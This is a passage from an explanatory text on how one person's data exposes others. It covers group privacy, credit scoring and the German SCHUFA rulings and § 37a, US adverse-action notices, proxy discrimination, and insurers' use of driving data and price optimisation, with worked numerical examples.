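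People can also lose without being offered anything. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two communities of ten people, the first of which cares much less about privacy. Suppose that a platform's full knowledge of a person's trait would cost that person $90 in the first community and $300 in the second, and is again worth $100 to the platform. Traits have a correlation of 0.05 within each community and 0.1 between them. The first community sells its data, which explains only about 4% of the variance in the trait of each member of the second. The platform and the sellers gain about $91 in total, but the second community loses about $122.

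Competition between platforms does not reliably help. It can make matters worse if people join different platforms to avoid being exposed by one another's disclosures and lose the benefit of being on the same network.

Acemoglu and colleagues' preferred remedy is a trusted intermediary that removes from each person's data whatever it reveals about people who refuse to share. For the sisters, the intermediary would subtract 0.8 times Dina's reading from Carla's before passing it on, and the platform would learn nothing about Dina from the result. But the intermediary needs Dina's data to do this, so she must give it her reading to keep the platform from inferring it.

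They also state that the platform would learn as much as before about people who share, which cannot be true if Carla shares and Dina refuses. About 64% of the variance in Carla's score is common to both sisters, so data that reveals nothing about Dina can explain at most 36% of the variance in Carla's score, compared with 50% before. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a simpler alternative: letting each person decide whether a company may use other people's data in the advertisements and services that person receives.

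### Groups whose members do not know they belong

Two sisters can at least discuss an offer, but the 21,800 shoppers with the purchase pattern cannot, because none of them knows the pattern exists. Some philosophers therefore argue for group privacy, the idea that a group has privacy interests beyond those of its individual members.

In 2014 the philosopher Luciano Floridi compared most people to sardines. A fishing boat tries to catch the shoal, not a particular sardine, so protecting the sardine means protecting the shoal. Floridi argues that a group can hold a right to privacy as a whole, much as a people can hold a right to self-determination that no citizen holds alone. With Linnet Taylor and Bart van der Sloot, he edited the 2017 collection *Group Privacy*. Taylor's work on mobile-phone data in poorer countries shows why data that names no one may still harm a group. Totals showing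 where displaced people are moving would help an aid agency, but they would also help an armed group that wanted to attack those people.

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt separates groups by how they form. The table applies his distinctions to the question of whether members can defend themselves.

| Kind of group | Example | Do members know they belong? | Can they act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
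| Collective, which people join for a shared purpose | Trade union | Yes | Yes, through officers and votes |
| Ascriptive, based on a trait people inherit or acquire | Ethnic minority, people with diabetes | Usually | Often, through associations |
| Ad hoc, which somebody else assembles for a purpose | Shoppers with the purchase pattern | Usually not | Not unless somebody tells them |

An ethnic minority has a history, organisations and often some legal protection. Its members can notice that a bank keeps refusing them and complain together. A retailer may instead group customers by a combination of purchases that has no name, and the members may change when it retrains the model. Mittelstadt argues that groups like the retailer's still have a privacy interest, because others are constructing an identity for the members without involving them.

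The two kinds of group can overlap. An algorithm that sorts people by postcode and surname may mostly pick out one ethnic minority, whose members might then notice the pattern. People who share only a taste for unscented lotion are less likely to notice it.

### Viljoen's account of data as a relation between people

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Viljoen (2021) bases a hypothetical case on a real project. In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI had given 19 companies and universities images of prisoners' tattoos so they could develop software to recognise people and gang symbols. Viljoen imagines a company selling such software to the police. Adam's tattoo is in the training data, and the police detain Ben because he has the same tattoo.

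If the authorities photographed Adam in prison against his will, a right to refuse would probably protect both men. In Viljoen's second version of the story, Adam, who has left his gang and regrets joining it, posts his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang symbol to help identify other members. The website's new owner uses the photograph as Adam intended, so nobody has violated Adam's privacy, but Ben is still detained.

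Viljoen calls the link between Adam and the company a vertical relation, and the link between Adam and Ben a horizontal one. Privacy law mostly concerns vertical relations. Horizontal relations connect everyone whose tattoos trained the software with everyone the police might use it on. Ben therefore has the same interest in the training data whether the photograph came from Adam, a stranger or Ben himself.

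Viljoen accepts that data collection creates externalities but finds the term misleading. A factory would stop polluting if it could do so for free, whereas a company collects Adam's data because it reveals something about people like Ben. Acemoglu and colleagues' model already reflects this, since its platform profits from what each person's data reveals about others. Viljoen and the economists disagree more deeply about remedies. An economist can look for a price or tax that makes buyers account for the harm to outsiders. Viljoen thinks some uses of data are wrong because they deepen inequality, and paying Ben for his time in a cell would not make a discriminatory policing system fair.

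Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to decide which kinds of data collection and use are legitimate. Technical tools could support such decisions. Attribute privacy, for example, can hide a fact about a whole population, but somebody must first decide which facts to hide.

### Only individuals have interests

A sceptic can reply that a group cannot feel shame, lose a job or pay a higher premium. When an insurer charges more to the shoppers who fit the pattern, 21,800 people are worse off, and the group is not a further victim. This is a serious objection to Floridi's view, especially for ad hoc groups like these shoppers, who cannot make decisions or keep secrets as a group the way a union can.

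But the case for collective protection does not depend on Floridi being right. Acemoglu and colleagues count only individual gains and losses, and the sisters in their example still end up worse off through individually reasonable choices. Viljoen's argument also works if every interest belongs to an individual person. Ben's interest in any one photograph is weak, because the software would work almost as well without it, but his interest in the whole collection is strong. He cannot protect that interest through choices about his own data.

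### Who may decide for the group

Group rights can harm members who disagree. If people with a certain tattoo could, as a group, forbid its use in training, Adam could not help the police even if he wanted to. Leaders of a religious minority might block a health study that some of its members would like to join. Ad hoc groups have no leaders, so a regulator, court or campaign group would have to speak for people who never chose it.

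Individual consent does not avoid the problem, because Adam's choice affects Ben without Ben's agreement. Restricting how organisations use a model, rather than who may contribute to it, could reduce the conflict. Adam could then share his photograph, but the police could not use a match as grounds to detain Ben. Letting targets opt out individually, as in the simpler alternative that Acemoglu and colleagues mention, would also leave dissenting members free. But if healthy people accept health scoring to get a discount, an insurer may treat refusal as a sign of illness.

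### Inferences that help

Many horizontal relations benefit the people they connect. Viljoen notes that one person's genetic test can help relatives detect a disease early. A patient who joins a cancer study helps strangers. In the sisters' case, if each valued her privacy at less than the platform gained, sharing would create more value than it destroyed, though the platform might keep most of the gain. A rule that let any member of a group veto the use of shared patterns would stop beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

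Barocas and Nissenbaum use medicine as a model for separating consent from the question of whether a practice is acceptable. Before researchers ask patients for consent, a review board considers whether the likely benefits to the patients or to society justify the risks. A patient's consent cannot make an unacceptable study acceptable. Barocas and Nissenbaum think consent and anonymity still have a place in data protection, but only within similar limits on what companies may ask and do.

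Ethics review of medical research would need to change to protect the people a model is applied to as well as those whose data trained it. Under the Common Rule, the US federal rules on research with human subjects, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a research risk. A board following these rules could examine how a study treats the patients whose records train a model, but would not consider what an insurer might later do with the model to people outside the study.

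## What happens when lenders score people by the records of others?

Credit bureaus collect people's repayment records and sell lenders a score for each applicant. Lawmakers have long paid attention to the people being scored. Since the 1970s, borrowers in the United States have had a right to know why a lender refused them. In Germany, judges and members of parliament argued through 2026 about what a credit bureau must explain and which facts it may use.

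### From other people's loans to one applicant's score

Lenders and bureaus fit scores to records that show what was known about past borrowers when they applied and whether they repaid. A common way of turning these records into a formula is logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight, adds the weights up to a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A computer adjusts the weights until the formula makes the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. Suppose that a lender's past customers produce this formula, in which each fact counts as 1 if true and 0 if false:

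z = −4.0 + 1.8 × (missed a payment last year) + 0.7 × (opened three or more accounts last year) + 0.9 × (shops at stores whose other customers repaid badly)

The lender then applies it to four new people.

| Applicant | Missed payment | Several new accounts | Shops at those stores | z | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | No | No | No | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Priya | No | No | Yes | −3.1 | 4.3% |
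| Hugo | No | Yes | Yes | −2.4 | 8.3% |
| Omar | Yes | No | No | −2.2 | 10.0% |

If the lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 4%, it accepts Lena and refuses the rest. Priya has never missed a payment. Out of 1,000 people like her, about 43 would default and 957 would repay, but the lender refuses all 1,000.

Every weight in the formula comes from other people's behaviour, including the weight on Omar's missed payment. But Omar missed the payment himself, and he could have expected a lender to hold it against him. The third fact describes Priya only by who else shops where she does.

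### The American Express letter

In 2008, American Express cut the credit limit of Kevin Johnson, an Atlanta businessman with a good payment history, from $10,800 to $3,800. The company told him in a letter that other customers who had used their cards where he had recently shopped had "a poor repayment history". The legal scholar Lori Andrews recounts the case in *Facebook Is Using You* (2012).

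The company could defend the practice as accurate. If where people shop predicts default even among those with clean records, a lender who ignores it will lend too much to some customers and recover the losses by charging others more. But Johnson could not have known that a purchase might count against him, and nothing he did with his own bills would have changed how strangers paid theirs. In the Credit CARD Act of 2009, Congress ordered a report on lenders who cut limits because of where people shop, but it did not ban the practice.

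### What an online shop learns from a phone and an email address

Lenders can score people on facts that aren't about borrowing. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. The shop recorded ten facts about each order, including the customer's device type and email provider, the time of day, and whether the customer had mistyped their email address.

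| Information used to predict default | AUC |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau score | 0.683 |
| The ten facts about the order | 0.696 |
| Both together | 0.736 |

The ten facts predicted default slightly better than the bureau's score, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. Customers who mistyped their email address defaulted about five times as often as those who did not. The gap in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as the gap between people with a median credit score and people at the 80th percentile.

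This kind of scoring helps some customers. Almost 15,600 of the purchases came from people for whom the bureau had no score, and for them the ten facts reached an AUC of 0.72. A shop that relied on the bureau would have had to refuse these customers or sell to them on credit without a score. Upstart, an American lender that considers applicants' education and work history as well as their credit files, reported a similar benefit to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2019. It said its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and charged those it approved 16% lower interest on average. Upstart made that comparison itself, and the German study covers small sums owed to one shop for a few weeks, so neither is much evidence about mortgages.

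The benefit may also shrink once people know how they are scored. Anyone can register a more respectable email address, and Berg and colleagues point out that customers might change their behaviour if lenders used such facts widely. But people who couldn't afford an iPhone would still get a worse score for not having one.

### Who gains from a more flexible model

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) asked in *Predictably Unequal?* what would happen if mortgage lenders replaced logistic regression with machine learning. They used more than nine million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years, once with logistic regression and once with a random forest. A random forest averages many decision trees and can pick up combinations of facts that a simple formula misses.

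The random forest predicted better, and it also changed which borrowers looked safe. About 65% of white and Asian borrowers had a lower estimated risk than before, compared with about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a simulated market where lenders set interest rates by the new estimates, slightly more people got loans and the gap in approval rates between ethnic groups narrowed a little, but the gap in interest rates grew.

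None of the models had the borrowers' ethnicity as an input, but a flexible model might infer it from other data and use it as a hidden predictor, a form of proxy discrimination. Fuster and colleagues tested for this and found that it explained only a minor part of the change. Most of the change arose because the random forest captured the relationships between income, loan size, credit score and default more precisely. Removing ethnic information more thoroughly would therefore not have eliminated the differences, and a lender could produce them without intending to discriminate. The data cover only loans that lenders granted in a cautious period after the financial crisis, so the simulation provides little evidence about people they turned away.

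### When the file is nearly empty

Credit-scoring models have little data on people who have borrowed little. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, examined the US credit files of 50 million people and found that standard scores predicted default 5% to 10% less accurately for low-income and minority borrowers than for others.

Blattner and Nelson examined two possible reasons why credit scores are less accurate for people outside the majority. The scoring formula might fit the majority and suit other people badly, in which case a better formula would help, or people's credit files might contain too little information. They found that the files were the main problem, since people with short histories or few accounts have "thin files" that give any formula little data to use.

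The less a lender knows about an applicant, the more its estimate of their risk depends on other people's records, so it can refuse safe borrowers who have short credit histories. Suppose that 8% of all applicants default and that a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 5%. Two applicants each have a true risk of 3%. The first has a long credit history, so the lender gives that history a weight of 0.9 and the average a weight of 0.1, and estimates a risk of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5%. The second has a short one, which gets a weight of only 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7%. The lender accepts the first applicant and refuses the second, although they are equally safe.

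Blattner and Nelson modeled the mortgage market and estimated that if scores were equally precise for all groups, the gaps in approval rates and the misdirected lending to disadvantaged groups would both fall by about half. Staying out of a lender's data can therefore do more harm than staying out of a retailer's, since a borrower with no file may lose the loan, while a shopper with no loyalty card keeps her 2% estimate and loses a few offers.

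### Who makes the decision, the bank or the bureau?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under Article 15, someone subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

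For years these rights did little for people refused credit in Germany. SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau, regarded its scores as information and left the decision to the bank, which could not explain a score it had bought. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had also ruled in 2014 that SCHUFA could keep its formula, weights and comparison groups secret. According to Blasek (2025), people who asked about their scores got general information, the name of a method such as logistic regression, and a number. One example was a "base score" of 99.62%, with separate scores for banks, mail-order firms and other trades. They did not learn which of their details counted, or how much.

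A lender had refused a woman credit, and she wanted the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain her score. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the bank would not have it and the bureau would not be obliged to give it.

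A second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), followed on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of a bureau's score. The Court said that the bureau must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result. A bureau that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. The Court did not list the items an explanation has to contain, as vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, observes.

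### The German rulings of October 2026

The legal scholar Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, accuses most German civil courts of carrying on with "business as usual" and finding new arguments for their old position. She contrasts Germany with France, where private bureaus may not collect data on consumers at all.

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases brought by people who had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to give a fuller explanation. SCHUFA won all four appeals and the cases went back to Dresden, but Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, shows that the written reasons still limit what it can withhold. When a score was decisive in a customer's dealings with a lender or retailer, SCHUFA must tell that customer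 what rating it gave each category of data and how much each category counted relative to the others. It cannot refuse by appealing to trade secrecy in general terms.

The judges also made it easier to show that a score was decisive. A refused customer cannot see how the bank made its decision, and the judges criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof. The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls the new rule "lightning and thunder". If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal soon follows, the court presumes that the score caused the refusal.

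Hubrig objects that people who merely want to know how SCHUFA rates them get no explanation of the weights until they have lost a loan or a flat, when it can only limit the damage. The judges even doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the base score, which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The GDPR partly supports them, since Article 15 ties the explanation to automated decisions and no decision has been based on an unused score. But the article requires an explanation "at least" in those cases, which leaves room for a broader reading.

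### Which facts a German score may use

Meanwhile, Parliament had used the exception for national laws in Article 22 to write a new rule, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which came into force on 20 November 2026. The rule lets a company make fully automated decisions using a score that predicts how someone will behave under a contract, or a bureau's score of their ability and willingness to pay, but only under certain conditions. Nobody may score a minor. A recognised statistical method must show that each fact used is relevant to the prediction, and the rule bars some facts even if they predict well.

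Rijo lists the kinds of data in SCHUFA's older scores, as the October judgments describe them. The new rule applies to them as follows.

| Data in the older scores | Position under § 37a |
|---|---|
| Date of birth, gender | Barred |
| Address data | Barred |
| Number of addresses used in business dealings | Barred if it counts as address data |
| Past payment defaults | Allowed, with conditions on which debts count |
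| Credit applications in the past year | Allowed if demonstrably relevant |
| Amount of credit in use | Allowed if demonstrably relevant |
| Length of credit history | Allowed if demonstrably relevant |

The rule also bars the use of names, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and the GDPR's special categories, such as health, ethnicity and religion. An unpaid debt may count against someone if, for example, a court has confirmed it. It may also count if the creditor has sent two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned the debtor that a bureau might take the debt into account, and the debtor has not objected.

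The old law allowed scores to use address data as long as they did not rest on it "exclusively". The German parliament's legal affairs committee explained in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) that this rule underrated the risk of discrimination and was easy to evade. A bureau could add one other fact and keep using the address. Scoring people by their street resembles what American Express did with shops, since in both cases strangers' debts lower a person's score.

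The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to an outright ban on address and account data, which it said would endanger established fraud checks and harm consumers. The committee replied that fraud checks, such as automatic address matching in online shops, fall outside the rule. The concern about harm to consumers has some force for people with little credit history. A bank statement that shows five years of rent paid on time is evidence of the applicant's own reliability, and without it a score depends more on other people's records. The committee's response was that account payments reveal a great deal about how someone lives. Special rules still require lenders to look at income, so an applicant's salary can count in the lender's own assessment.

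A list of barred facts does not include every fact that is closely related to a barred one. Length of credit history is not on the list, but it is closely tied to age because no 22-year-old has a 20-year record. Most of the furniture shop's ten facts are not on the list either. A lender could still ask whether an applicant used an iPhone if it could show that the answer predicts default, and Berg and colleagues showed that it does.

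The German data protection regulators published their reading of § 37a six days after it took effect, in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They treat it purely as an exception to Article 22. It doesn't entitle anyone to process personal data, so a company still needs one of the general legal grounds in the GDPR. It also doesn't apply directly when a person makes the final decision and the score only informs it, and Germany could not extend it to such cases without breaching EU law. But the regulators expect companies to take its lists into account there too, when they weigh their own interests against the customer's or ask whether they need a particular fact.

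The regulators' reading also affects Hubrig's complaint. Anyone who produces a score covered by § 37a must disclose, on request, the personal data and criteria used, the weighting of the criteria that influenced the score most, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. The person does not have to wait for a refusal before asking. But if the rule applies only to automated decisions, a bureau may argue that it does not cover a score no lender has relied on, which would revive Hubrig's complaint.

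### Notices of refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an application to notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Lenders must also send this "adverse-action notice" for many cuts to an existing customer's credit limit. If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the person to the score, the main factors that lowered it, and a free copy of the report so they can dispute mistakes.

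A lender must tell people why their score was too low, not only that it was. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points for each fact with the average for all applicants, then reporting the facts on which the applicant fell furthest behind. In the invented formula, if 20% of applicants have several new accounts and 10% shop at the stores whose customers repay badly, the average penalties are 0.14 and 0.09. Hugo's are 0.7 and 0.9, so he is 0.56 behind on accounts and 0.81 behind on stores, and his notice lists the stores first.

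The same commentary doesn't require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so they may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In 2023 the CFPB told lenders that used complex models to be more precise. It advised that if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of their spending behaviour, a reason such as "purchasing history" would probably be too general. By that standard, the explanation American Express sent Johnson in 2008 was unusually specific.

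The reasons lenders give for their decisions help individuals, whereas the American rule against disparate impact concerns groups. Under that rule, a policy that is neutral in its wording can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on, say, women or Black applicants and the lender either has no sufficient business need for it or could meet that need in a less harmful way. The rule suits results like those of Fuster and colleagues, where nobody used ethnicity. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, so auditors testing for disparate impact often estimate race with BISG.

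In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise it. The proposal kept the duty to send notices. For mortgages, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact does not depend on Regulation B. For credit cards and personal loans, federal regulators would have to look for intent to discriminate, which is hard to find in a formula fitted to past repayments.

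### Does an explanation help the person it is given to?

An explanation helps when the lender has a fact wrong. If Omar learns that a missed payment raised his estimated risk from 1.8% to 10%, but he paid on time, he can have the entry corrected and the estimate will fall. Germany has strengthened this kind of help with a new version of § 30 of the Federal Data Protection Act, published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). A lender that refuses a consumer loan because of a bureau's information must promptly tell the applicant what it received, which database it consulted and which categories of data it considered.

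Priya's facts are all correct. A truthful explanation would be that people who shop where she does have repaid badly, and that she would pass if she shopped elsewhere. This would follow the EU Court's suggestion to show how different data would have changed the result. But shopping elsewhere would not make her any more likely to repay, and she cannot challenge the weight given to where she shops by pointing to her own conduct, because her conduct did not produce it. A thin credit file is worse, since the only remedy may be to borrow and wait.

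A person's score can also change because the weights do. If next year's customers repay better and the weight on those stores falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Priya's estimated risk drops from 4.3% to 2.4% and the lender accepts her. Scores can also get worse for people whose circumstances haven't changed. In spring 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA began to introduce a new score, which Hubrig describes as having twelve supposedly transparent criteria. From March to May, consumer advice centres recorded cases of people whose scores had fallen, sometimes sharply, although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. According to vzbv (2026), the reasons remained unclear to those affected. People go to advice centres when they have a complaint, so we can't tell from these cases how common such falls were. For these customers, though, a published list of criteria was not enough to understand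 their own results.

The third disclosure on the German list, how meaningful the score is, comes closest to showing that the score describes a group of people. The Bundestag committee suggested that bureaus could convey it with a Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. The bureau score in the furniture study would have a Gini of about 0.37. But the Gini measures how well the score ranks all customers, so it is the same for a customer with many credit records as for one with almost none. It would be more useful to tell Priya that, of 1,000 people with her score, about 957 repaid.

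She could then ask for a person to decide, as § 37a allows. The value of that right depends on what the person may consider. A bank employee who only looks at the same formula will reach the same answer, but one who accepts a payslip or a landlord's reference has evidence about Priya herself. The committee seems to have expected limited reviews, since its cost estimate assumed about 20,000 challenges a year across some dozen companies and allowed 15 minutes for each, including the time to fetch the data and write a reply.

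An explanation may help other people more than the person who receives it. Johnson's letter did not show him how to restore his limit, but it made public a practice that no cardholder could have detected alone. In Germany, the act that created § 37a also added it to the statute that lets consumer associations sue companies to stop unlawful practices, so an association that found a barred fact in a score could now go to court for everyone the score affects. It could not use § 37a against a fact like the type of phone, which is lawful to use as long as other people's repayments show that it predicts default.

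## What happens when insurers price and pay by prediction?

Insurers set people's premiums using other people's records long before credit scores existed. An insurer cannot know which customers will crash a car this year, so it groups people who share traits such as age and postcode into risk classes and charges each member according to what earlier members claimed. The life insurer in the coffee example did the same when it raised Gertrude's premium because of a study of other coffee drinkers.

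Machine learning lets insurers use far more facts to sort people into risk classes, including facts with no obvious link to the risk. It also lets them predict things other than claims, such as how large a price rise a customer will accept or when a patient should be ready to leave a nursing home.

### One driver in three risk classes

Marta, an invented 23-year-old, has never had an accident. Her insurer covers 10,000 young drivers in her city. Each year 10% of them make a claim, and the average claim costs $6,000. The insurer works out the premium for any class as

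premium = p × C / (1 − k)

where p is the share of the class that claims in a year, C is the average cost of a claim, and k is the share of the premium that the insurer keeps for expenses and profit, here 25%. As a young driver in the city, Marta pays 0.10 × 6,000 / 0.75 = $800.

The insurer then asks its customers to install an app that records how they drive, and finds that drivers who often brake hard claim more. Marta often brakes hard. A year later the insurer looks separately at drivers who, like her, brake hard mainly in dense traffic, and finds that they claim less than average.

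| Marta's class | Drivers in it | Share who claim each year | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| All young drivers in the city | 10,000 | 10% | $800 |
| Those who often brake hard | 4,000 | 16% | $1,280 |
| Those who brake hard mainly in dense traffic | 1,000 | 7% | $560 |

Marta drives the same way under all three premiums. A premium is actuarially fair if it matches the expected cost of the risk, and all three of hers do, apart from the allowance for expenses. Actuarial fairness determines how the insurer should price a class once it has chosen one, but not which class Marta belongs in.

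The competing principle is solidarity, under which people share the cost of illness or accidents whatever their individual risk, so low-risk members knowingly pay part of high-risk members' costs. Lawmakers have chosen solidarity for some kinds of insurance. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the example of the US Affordable Care Act, which bars health insurers from discriminating by health status.

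### The insurers' case for narrow classes

The 6,000 young drivers who seldom brake hard claim at a rate of 6%, so each would pay $480 in a class of their own. In the broad class each pays $800. The extra $320 each, $1.92 million in total, helps cover the costs of the other 4,000 drivers. Insurers call this a cross-subsidy and argue that careful drivers should not have to pay it.

Competition also makes the subsidy hard to keep. If a rival uses driving data to find the careful drivers and offers them a $500 premium, they will leave. Marta's insurer would then have customers who cost $1,280 each and pay $800. So a broad class tends to last only if the law requires every insurer to use it.

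Insurers can also use driving data in place of cruder facts such as age and sex. A young man who drives gently benefits if his insurer looks at how he brakes instead of assuming that he drives like other young men. Prince and Schwarcz accept that when a trait such as sex merely stands in for something an insurer could measure, cheap data about that thing can reduce stereotyping.

These arguments weaken as the classes shrink. Chance typically moves a 7% claim rate by about 0.8 percentage points in a class of 1,000 drivers and by about 3.6 points in a class of 50, so an insurer can badly misprice drivers in a very narrow class. At the other extreme, an insurer that foresaw every accident would charge a driver who was going to crash the full cost of the crash, so the policy would no longer insure her.

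### When the law bars a fact that predicts claims

EU Directive 2004/113 required insurers to stop using sex to set individual premiums and benefits. Article 5(2) let member states exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law. On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012. The Court objected that an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim of treating men and women equally, and this objection applied whether or not the statistics were right.

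Removing sex from a pricing model does not remove the information it carried, because other facts about customers can predict it. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, and men cost it $600 a year in claims while women cost it $400. Ignoring expenses, a unisex premium is $500. The insurer then adds whether a customer shops at a men's clothing store, an example from *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020). If 40% of the men and 5% of the women do, shoppers cost $578 on average and everyone else costs $477. An insurer that prices by predicted claims will therefore charge shoppers about $100 more, including a woman who buys her husband's shirts there, even though women cost $400 on average. With enough facts of this kind, premiums will approach $600 for men and $400 for women, although the model has no data on anyone's sex.

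Prince and Schwarcz call this proxy discrimination and define it by two conditions. Using a neutral-looking fact must burden a protected group more heavily, which is the disparate impact that American lending rules address, and the fact must be useful to the company at least partly because of that impact. Comparing men only with men tests the second condition. Male shoppers and male non-shoppers both cost $600, so shopping at the store doesn't help predict cost once the insurer knows a customer's sex.

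The second condition matters because a fact can disadvantage one group while acting as a proxy for a different trait. In one of their examples, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. The model is probably discriminating by genetics, because membership would stop predicting claims among people with the same genetic risk. It is probably not discriminating by race, although Black applicants bear the cost, because membership would still predict claims among people of the same race.

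After laws barred American banks and insurers from using race, many deliberately used location as a proxy and refused to serve mostly Black districts. A model can use proxies without anyone intending it, because it uses whatever data predicts claims, even when nobody knows why the data is predictive. Prince and Schwarcz think this is close to inevitable when a barred trait, such as a person's genes, predicts cost in a way that no permitted data measures more directly. Deleting the obvious proxies only leads the model to less obvious ones.

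Their argument does not apply to every trait. They cite a study by Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum, who found that the credit-based scores one insurer used for car insurance did not work as a proxy for income. Proxy discrimination also played only a minor part in Fuster and colleagues' mortgage study.

One remedy is to include the barred trait when fitting the model, then give everyone the same value for it when setting prices. In the clothing example, the formula assigns the $200 difference to sex and gives the store no weight. The insurer then prices every customer as though they were half male and half female, so everyone pays $500. If high-mileage drivers cost more within each sex, mileage keeps its weight, and men still pay more on average if they drive further.

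The European Commission (2011) made a similar distinction in its guidelines on the Test-Achats ruling. Insurers may use factors that correlate with sex if these are risk factors in their own right. Engine size is acceptable in car insurance even if men drive more powerful cars, but a driver's height or weight is not. The ruling is a clean test of the theory because it barred a single trait that had predictive value. But checking whether a model has inferred sex from other data requires knowing the customers' sex, which is the obstacle to audits that Dwork and Mulligan described.

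### Driving data and the drivers who never agreed

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar had sold data on the driving behaviour and precise locations of millions of vehicles without properly telling the drivers. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of the complaint, GM used a misleading process to enrol customers and recorded every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. It sold the data to third parties that included consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals, and insurers used the resulting reports to set rates and refuse cover.

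GM settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations. The FTC's final order bars GM from passing drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and requires it to give customers more information and choice.

Also in January 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity over similar conduct. According to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025), the state alleges that the companies hid tracking software in other firms' mobile apps and gathered trillions of miles of location data from over 45 million people. It also alleges that Allstate used the data in its own underwriting and sold it to other insurers, which raised premiums or denied cover. The digital rights group EFF says this was the Texas attorney general's first lawsuit under the state's data privacy act.

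The case has stalled over whether Texas courts can hear it. A trial judge ruled in April 2025 that neither company had enough connection with the state, as Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports. Texas appealed, and the appeal judges seemed divided at a hearing on 21 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). By then no court had considered whether the allegations were true.

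Both cases concern the drivers' own data, and proper consent would resolve most of the complaint. But a nurse who drives home at two in the morning and pays more for insurance because other people who drive at that hour crash more often would still have a complaint, even if her data were accurate and she had shared them willingly.

Each person who agrees to share data also makes it more expensive for others to refuse, as with the two sisters who sold their health data. Suppose that half of the careful drivers in Marta's city install the app and get the $480 premium. The insurer's remaining 7,000 customers are 3,000 careful drivers and the 4,000 who brake hard, with a combined claim rate of 11.7%. Their premium rises from $800 to about $937. If nearly all the careful drivers join, the few who value their privacy will pay close to $1,280.

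### Charging more to customers who will put up with it

Insurers can also predict how customers react to prices. In price optimisation, an insurer varies premiums based on factors unrelated to risk or its own expenses, such as how likely a customer is to shop around.

Documents that Allstate filed in Maryland in 2013 give a rare public view of how an insurer sets prices by prediction. The news site The Markup (2020) analysed them with Consumer Reports. Allstate had built a new risk model and used it to calculate a new premium for each of about 93,000 customers. It proposed to adjust each old premium by a personal factor, listed in a 1,101-page table, instead of moving everyone to the new premium. The factor drew on "retention models", which estimated how likely a customer was to stay after a price change from dozens of facts, such as the number of vehicles and the age of the youngest driver.

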